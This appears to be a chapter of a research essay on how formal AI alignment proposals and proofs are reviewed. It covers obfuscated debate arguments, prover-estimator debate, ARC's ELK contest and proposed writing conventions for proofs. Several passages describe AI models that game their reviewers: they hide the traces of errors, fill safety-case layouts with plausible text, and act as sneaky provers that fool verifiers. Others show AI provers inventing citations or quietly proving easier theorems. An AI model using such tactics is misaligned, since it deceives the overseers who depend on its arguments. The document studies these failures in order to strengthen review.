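1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
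2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two claims is false. The honest debater would need to know something about the factors to identify a false one, and a debater who could always do so could work out the factors. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her argument, even though it is correct.

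In a longer argument, the judge is likely to miss a false step. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 50 at random. She finds the false step 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, every step she checks is correct, so she can't tell the argument from a sound one.

A debater needs no special knowledge to construct an obfuscated argument. She picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports her answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. If her answer is wrong, after many repetitions she will probably have several plausible false claims to use in her argument.

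Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could learn to distrust the RSA argument, since factoring is well known to be hard. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no general way to tell them from honest ones. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, so it doesn't show how often such arguments would succeed. Still, the arguments worked in a format with separate claims and explicit links between them, similar to the one that makes ordinary mistakes easier to find.

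### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a way to stop an obfuscated argument from winning. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true, not find the false one. Alice then has to pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she can't find a wrong probability, Bob wins.

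In the RSA example, Bob might give each of the first two claims a probability of one half, which is too low to establish the conclusion. Alice can't show that either number is wrong because she doesn't know the factors, so her inability to locate the flaw, which previously protected her, now counts against her.

The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using not much more computing power than she does. It also proves that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only if she can divide her claim into subclaims that the debaters can settle, and the resulting argument is "stable". Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't have a large effect on the main claim.

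This condition is demanding. Suppose an argument needs all of 100 independent subclaims to be true. If each has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but if each has a probability of 99%, the conclusion's probability falls to about 37%. No human judge can perceive the difference between 99.9% and 99%, yet it decides the outcome. Now suppose an argument has five independent lines of evidence and needs any three of them. Lowering the probability of each from 90% to 80% lowers the conclusion's probability only from about 99% to 94%. Michael Atiyah's comparison of a theorem to a building fits this second argument, and Bob can safely accept it, but he would reject the first even if every step were true.

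Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol can't distinguish true from false claims when the arguments for them are unstable. They think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right. This seems reasonable for AI safety, but a long proof that nobody has checked by machine is also an argument of this kind.

The results also depend on training that brings both debaters close to their best strategies, and they concern questions from the training distribution. As with the reward proof, good average performance on those questions doesn't guarantee an honest answer to an unusual one.

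The paper is itself a formal alignment proposal, and the main theorem in its first version failed because of how the researchers had defined stability. Their definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others, while the corrected definition uses the chance that each subclaim is true on its own. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the current version dates from July 2026. Both definitions express the same reasonable idea in words, so a reader who checked only the informal explanation would have had no reason to object.

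### When the author learns what reviewers look for

Mathematical referees slow down when the writing becomes careless or less detailed. This helps them find errors because an honest author doesn't know that she has made a mistake, so she leaves traces of it. An author who learns from reviewers' verdicts can remove these traces without correcting the mistake. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the models stopped contradicting themselves, but their answers were only slightly more often correct.

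A model can also game the layout of a safety case. If the layout has a column for why the evidence supports the claim, a model rewarded for approval would learn to fill every cell with something plausible. If the model has to write numbered steps, it can spread a doubtful step over many smaller ones.

A flawed argument can become convincing without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a developer asks an AI system to prove a safety claim that happens to be false, and each flawed draft has a 5% chance of passing her checking software. If she generates 50 independent drafts, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass, and she can submit that one. She may sincerely believe that she has been careful. Confirmation bias makes this more likely, because a developer who is sure that a system is safe will see the rejected drafts as badly written rather than wrong.

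This also limits what we can learn from testing AI reviewers on planted errors. The experimenters chose those errors to represent ordinary mistakes, not for their ability to survive review. A format that raises recall from 70% to 90% on such errors might help much less against an author who has practiced on the same reviewer. Kirchner and colleagues measured a verifier's strength by how much training a sneaky prover needed to fool it reliably. An experimenter could compare two proof formats the same way, by training one sneaky prover to write in each and keeping the reviewer fixed. If the prover needed ten times as much training to get false proofs accepted in one format, that would be better evidence for the format than a high score on planted errors, although a stronger prover might still fool the reviewer.

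## Writing conventions for formal alignment proposals

Nobody seems to have compared two proof formats by training a model to cheat in each, so anyone writing a formal alignment proposal today has to choose its format on weaker evidence. Alignment researchers often publish a proposal first as a preprint or as a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Instead of journal review, the proposal gets whatever comments other researchers leave. A post may get dozens of objections or none, and a lack of objections doesn't show that anyone has checked the argument.

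Researchers also submit some proposals to machine learning conferences, where referees grade them. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from submissions to ICLR, a leading conference, and labeled each with the referees' soundness scores. Because a soundness score is one number for a whole paper, an author can learn from it that referees distrusted her argument, but not which step.

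### Proposals and counterexamples

In early 2022, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried a more targeted kind of review while working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK is the problem of training a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which a model trained that way would give a clearly wrong answer despite knowing better. The builder then changes the strategy to handle that situation, and the breaker looks for another one. The situation only has to be possible, and ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* concedes that such situations may never come up in practice.

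In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. They train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using cases where they know the answer. The breaker points out that two different strategies would answer all those cases correctly. The AI could report what it knows about the diamond, or it could predict what a person watching the camera would believe. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the second strategy produces a confident "yes". The training cases can't distinguish the two strategies because the owners labeled only cases they could judge. The hundred-state counterexample to the reward proof works in much the same way.

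The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then opened the builder's role to the public. A proposal could win a prize if the breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat it, so a prize didn't mean that ARC thought the proposal worked. ARC evaluated 30 proposals in the first round and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000.

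The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups the proposals into families by the counterexamples against them. Several entries contained counterexamples or tricks that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the entries converged more than it had expected. Because so many entries shared a weakness, ARC could answer a whole family with one counterexample.

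The format has an advantage over an ordinary comment thread, where a critic can just say she is unconvinced. A breaker has to produce a case, and others can check whether it does what she says, though they may still disagree about whether it applies. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader posted two rough proposals that ARC had intended its existing counterexamples to cover, and asked ARC to explain why they didn't qualify. A rough proposal makes this dispute hard to settle, because its author can always say that she meant something slightly different. If the reader had numbered the assumptions in each proposal, ARC could have replied by naming the one that fails in the diamond case.

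The contest also doesn't measure how many flaws a breaker misses, because nobody planted errors in the proposals. An unbroken proposal may still have flaws that the breaker wasn't imaginative enough to find.

### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well reviewers agree about safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for empirical safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

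Before the discussions, two researchers who compared the same proposals agreed on the better one 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore limited the test to clear cases, in which one researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. They estimate that other researchers agree with the label on these 92 pairs 77% of the time. One researcher supplied 38 of the labels, so a model's score partly measures how well it predicts that person's taste.

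The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. When Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), two scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

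The proposals in TASTE are all 200 to 250 words long and have the same layout: a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach. TASTE therefore can't show whether layout matters. Its proposals also describe experiments to run and contain no theorems, so choosing the better proposal is a different task from finding a false step in a proof.

The discussions are more useful for an author. Baig and colleagues recorded them and used an AI model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 23% of cases, the researchers expected different experimental results, and in 21% they put different weights on qualities such as novelty and importance. But in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found its text confusing. These were experienced people reading 250-word texts in a layout they had seen many times. They were working fast, with 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals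 and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Formal proposals are much longer, and a reader who misreads a definition may never have a partner to correct the mistake.

### A definition that failed

Published alignment theorems do contain errors. The prover-estimator debate paper is a good example because the fault was in one definition, that of a stable argument. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims barely affect its main claim. The first version of the paper formalized this with conditional probabilities, and the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim alone.

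The two definitions can behave very differently. Suppose subclaim B has a probability of 0.001, and the joint probability of A and B is 0.0009. The probability of A given B is then 0.0009/0.001, or 90%. If an estimator gives 0.0004 for the joint probability, it is off by only 0.0005, but the estimated probability of A given B drops to 40%, because dividing by 0.001 multiplies the error by 1,000. This example shows why the definitions aren't interchangeable, though it doesn't retrace the failed proof.

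The phrase "small changes in the probabilities" fits both definitions, which probably delayed the discovery. A reader who compared the plain explanation with the formal definition would have found that they matched, because the explanation didn't say what each probability was conditional on. If the explanation had included one argument that is stable under the definition and one that is unstable, readers could have checked both by calculation.

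### A format that AI provers have to follow

Mathematicians and engineers have proposed most remedies for such problems separately. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines several of them in an open-source system where some AI agents write mathematical proofs and others check them. An, Ye and colleagues designed its rules around faults they had seen in the work of leading models. The models invented citations, wrote "clearly" where the hard part should have been, and sometimes proved an easier theorem than the one given, for example by strengthening an assumption. The AI agent that made the reward claim provable in Lean also strengthened an assumption.

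QED's provers have to write in a fixed format:

- With every cited result, the prover gives its exact statement, its source and location, and a check that each of its conditions holds in the present proof.
- The prover puts a tag around every new and difficult step. Inside the tag, it has to spell out every bound and case, and may not use words such as "clearly" or "obviously".
- The prover sets out the argument as a tree of subgoals under the main claim, with the conditions of cited theorems among them.

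The checking agents first compare the claim the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, and reject any discrepancy. They also look up the citations and check the tree of subgoals. Only if the proof passes these checks do they read it step by step, objecting to any hard step without a tag. They also object to any routine step with a tag, because a prover could otherwise tag everything.

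An and colleagues tried QED on 18 research projects from specialists, and it solved five. In one configuration, the checkers accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and the specialists agreed with all 17 verdicts. That is a good record, but with only 17 proofs about a handful of problems, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 16%. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

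To see what the rules contribute, An and colleagues removed some of them on two probability problems. Without the citation format, the prover misstated a theorem in some attempts and used it where it didn't apply. In others, it applied the theorem correctly but explained the step so poorly that specialists would have had trouble checking it. Both problems needed a lower and an upper bound, and without the tags, the prover wrote out the easier lower bound but only sketched the upper one. An and colleagues acknowledge that these are observations of an AI author on two problems. The observations don't show whether the rules help a human reviewer catch more errors in the finished text.

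### Six conventions

An author can adopt six conventions without special software. None is new, and their evidence varies a lot.

A writer should name the range of every average and every quantifier (a phrase such as "for every policy" or "there is a state"). This exposes terms that change meaning partway through a proof, like the bare E in the reward proof or the two sets of lookups in the proof of OAEP. The evidence for this convention is mainly errors that people explained after finding them, and the temporal logic experiments, where readers supplied an "always" that the formula lacked. Nobody has given reviewers the same flawed proof with and without the extra labels. The convention has few drawbacks besides some clutter. Software can lose a small mark when it extracts text, as it lost the overbar in Chapter 6, so a short word is a safer label than an accent.

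Next, she should number the assumptions and cite them at each step that uses them. A hidden premise is then easier to notice, because the step that needs it has no number to cite. This convention has the best experimental support of the six, though all of it is indirect. In the Theoria experiment, hidden premises were the kind of error that AI judges caught much more often when checking step by step, but this checking also used more calls per proof. Rewriting proofs in modules that state their premises helped AI reviewers even when they read the whole proof at once. The only evidence for human readers is a small experiment with Ender, which also gave its users several other kinds of help.

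Numbering assumptions makes a proof longer, and an author can still cite A1 for a claim that A1 doesn't support. Readers can catch that error only by comparing the step with the assumption, but the comparison is short. Software can also list any assumption that no step cites. Such an assumption is either unnecessary or, more worryingly, used somewhere without a citation.

Authors should mark the steps their conclusion depends on and prove them in full. This convention is for authors who write out the easy parts and hurry through the hard one, as the AI systems in *First Proof* tended to do and as QED's prover did without its tags. Referees already look for the hard step, and the mark would save them time. But an honest author marks the step she finds difficult, which may not be the one that is wrong. In the reward proof, for example, the author thought the first and third brackets were routine.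 The conclusion of a short chain depends on every step, so the mark is informative only if the author keeps it for steps that are new or that depend on a fact about the real system. Reviewers can reduce the risk of being misdirected by choosing which steps to check before looking at the author's marks.

When a proof relies on an outside theorem, the author should restate the theorem, cite its location, and show that each condition holds. This would have helped with OCB2 and the heat equation solution in *First Proof*, where the proofs used correct theorems outside their conditions. The evidence that reviewers benefit is weaker than these cases suggest. In the Theoria experiment, holistic review already caught nearly all the misapplied theorems, so the format had almost no room to help. A restatement may also be wrong, and a reader who has one is less likely to open the original. This convention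 is the most laborious one for an author who uses many outside results, but QED shows that an AI system can do much of the copying and checking.

A proposal should state each formal claim in plain language too, and give a case that the claim does not cover. Reviewers need a precise plain version to notice when a formal statement has drifted from its intended meaning, because automatic probes miss most unfaithful statements. But a plain version alone may make their judgments worse, as inaccurate English comments did for programmers judging formal conditions. The excluded case is meant to counter this by showing where the plain version would mislead. There is some reason to expect this to work, because readers of temporal logic tended to imagine only behavior that both satisfied a formula and succeeded. However, no experiment has tested this, and choosing a good case takes judgment, since an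 absurd one would meet the requirement without informing the reader.

Finally, an author should list what would refute her claim. The list gives outside readers a place to start looking for counterexamples, and it exposes claims so vague that nothing could count against them. It resembles a list of defeaters in a safety case, but each entry has to be something another person could observe or calculate, which rules out entries such as "the reward model may be inaccurate". The evidence that such lists help is thin. ARC's contest shows only that people will produce counterexamples when asked and paid. One drawback for the author is reputational, because a rival can quote the list against her. She may also fill it with tests she knows her claim will pass.

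### The reward proof, rewritten

The original proof assumes that R̂ differs from R by at most ε on average. To apply the first convention, the author has to replace "on average" with an average over the training states, E_train. The third bracket compares the two rewards on the states that the chosen policy q picks, so it needs E_q:

```
Given:    E_train |R̂ − R| ≤ ε
Needed:   E_q |R̂ − R| ≤ ε
```

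No assumption connects these lines, and the proof stops here.

The vertical bars settle a second ambiguity that is easy to miss in the original wording. "Differs by at most ε on average" could mean that the errors are small on average, or only that positive and negative errors cancel out. Suppose two equally likely training states have true rewards of 1 and 0, and the learned reward swaps them. The errors are −1 and +1, so their average is 0, but the policy that maximizes R̂ picks the wrong state and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1. With the bars, both errors have size 1, so the average is 1.

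The author can repair the proof by placing a limit, C, on how much more often any state s comes up under a policy π than in training. P_π(s) and P_train(s) denote these two frequencies, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A formal claim can be followed by a plain-language version and an example of what it excludes. For instance, a proposal might claim that the chosen policy q loses at most 2Cε of true reward compared with any policy p that satisfies A2. In plain words, optimizing a learned reward that is accurate in training loses little true reward, as long as the policy picks no state much more often than training did. This excludes a policy that always picks one state that was rare in training.

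A1  E_train |R̂ − R| ≤ ε.
A2  P_π(s) ≤ C × P_train(s) for every state s.
A3  q satisfies A2, and no policy that satisfies A2 has a higher
    average learned reward.

The argument depends mainly on step 1, which shows that E_π[R] and E_π[R̂] differ by at most Cε for every policy π that satisfies A2. They differ by at most E_π |R̂ − R|, because errors of opposite sign can only cancel. Applying A2 to each state in the average gives E_π |R̂ − R| ≤ C × E_train |R̂ − R|, which is at most Cε by A1. Step 2 uses A3 to give E_p[R̂] ≤ E_q[R̂]. Step 3 combines step 1 for p, step 2, and step 1 for q to give E_p[R] − E_q[R] ≤ 2Cε.

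THE CLAIM FAILS TO APPLY TO A SYSTEM IF SOMEBODY FINDS
  - a state that q picks more than C times as often as training did;
  - an average error above ε on a fresh sample of training states.
```

The proof cites no outside theorem, so it has none to restate.

In the example with 100 states, training visited each state 1% of the time, and q picks the bad one every time, so C = 100. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2. No policy can lose more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem is now true but its bound is too loose to be informative in this case. With 1,000 states and one bad one, ε falls to 0.001 and C rises to 1,000, so the bound is still 2. The original claim was that the loss would shrink as the average error fell.

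The theorem becomes useful if the developer keeps C small. Suppose she sets C = 5, so the policy can pick no state more than 5% of the time. The policy then maximizes learned reward by choosing equally among the 20 states that score highest on R̂, which are the bad state and 19 good ones. Its average true reward is 19 × 0.9/20 = 0.855. The best policy under the same limit gets 0.9, so the loss is 0.045, within the bound of 2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.1. The guarantee has a limitation that is visible in the claim, which compares q only with other policies that stay close to training. If the best state had been rare in training, q would hardly ever pick it.

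A reviewer can now challenge A2. For a language model, a "state" is a whole answer, so A2 requires that the trained model be at most C times as likely to give any answer as the model that produced the training data. A developer can calculate this ratio for any particular answer, but not for every possible answer. The usual penalty in training doesn't guarantee A2 either, because it limits an average of the ratio's logarithm rather than the largest ratio. A few rare answers could have ratios far above C without raising the average much.

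The last entry in the block reveals another problem that was hidden in the original proof. Nobody observes the true reward R. The developer can use a fresh sample of ratings to check how well R̂ predicts the raters' judgment, but the raters may share a mistake, so she can't really test A1 as it stands. She could restate the theorem with R as the raters' judgment, which she can measure, and then argue separately that the raters are right. That second argument, which the three-line proof omitted, would probably be the weakest part of the proposal.

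### Testing the conventions on reviewers

Rewriting one proof whose flaw is already known can't show that the conventions work. A proper test needs planted errors, several versions of each argument and reviewers who don't know which arguments are flawed.

The materials could be 12 short alignment arguments of about two pages, on topics such as reward learning, debate and monitoring. Each would have a sound version and several flawed ones. Every planted error would come with a numerical counterexample, so that experts couldn't disagree about whether it was an error. The experimenters would publish their predictions in advance:

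| Planted error | Convention that should help most |
|---|---|
| An average switches to another distribution halfway through | Named ranges |
| A step needs a premise that the text never states | Numbered assumptions |
| The hardest step is false and takes one line | Marked steps, proved in full |
| The argument uses a theorem outside its conditions | Restated theorems |
| The summary claims more than the theorem | Plain claim with an excluded case |
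| An assumption about the real system is false | List of refuting observations |
| A number is wrong | None |

Researchers who rewrite a flawed argument under the conventions may notice the flaw, but testing this needs a separate experiment. Experimenters could give researchers flawed arguments in ordinary prose and ask half to rewrite them under the six conventions and half to rewrite them only for clarity, without telling either group to look for errors. If the first group reported more of the planted flaws, the conventions would be helping authors find errors. Lamport's stories about structured proofs suggest that this effect could be larger than the effect on readers.

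In the test on readers, the version that follows the conventions has to contain the error as a sincere author would have left it, such as a wrong citation to A1 rather than a blank. Reviewers would see each argument in one of three versions: ordinary prose, prose that follows the conventions, or ordinary prose expanded to the same length as the convention version. Without the third version, the test could not show whether a benefit came from the conventions or only from reading a fuller account.

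If reviewers find half the errors in ordinary prose, experimenters need about 170 reviews of flawed arguments in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. That takes 85 reviewers if each reads 12 arguments, four in each version, two of them flawed. At half an hour per argument, each reviewer would work for six hours. The experiment would actually need somewhat more reviewers, because reviews by the same person aren't independent. TASTE used only ten researchers, so recruiting is probably the main obstacle.

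An objection would count only if the reviewer identified the faulty step and gave a counterexample or the missing condition. Before grading, an assistant would rewrite the objections in a uniform style so that graders couldn't tell which version the reviewer had read. Objections to sound arguments would be used to measure precision. As in TASTE, reviewers would each record a verdict and their confidence independently, then discuss the argument in pairs and revise. The discussions would show how many errors reviewers missed because they misread the text and how many because they didn't know enough about reward models. The conventions should reduce the first kind of miss but can't reduce the second.

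Eighty-five people are too few to test the six conventions separately, but AI reviewers could test them first at low cost. The experimenters would remove one convention at a time and keep the instructions and the number of calls the same, which the Theoria comparison did not do. The human trial could then omit any convention whose removal made no difference, at the risk of discarding one that helps only people.

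The row for wrong numbers is a check against overstating the benefit of the conventions. If reviewers of the convention version also caught many more arithmetic slips, the unfamiliar layout probably just made them read more slowly, and the benefit might fade once they got used to it.
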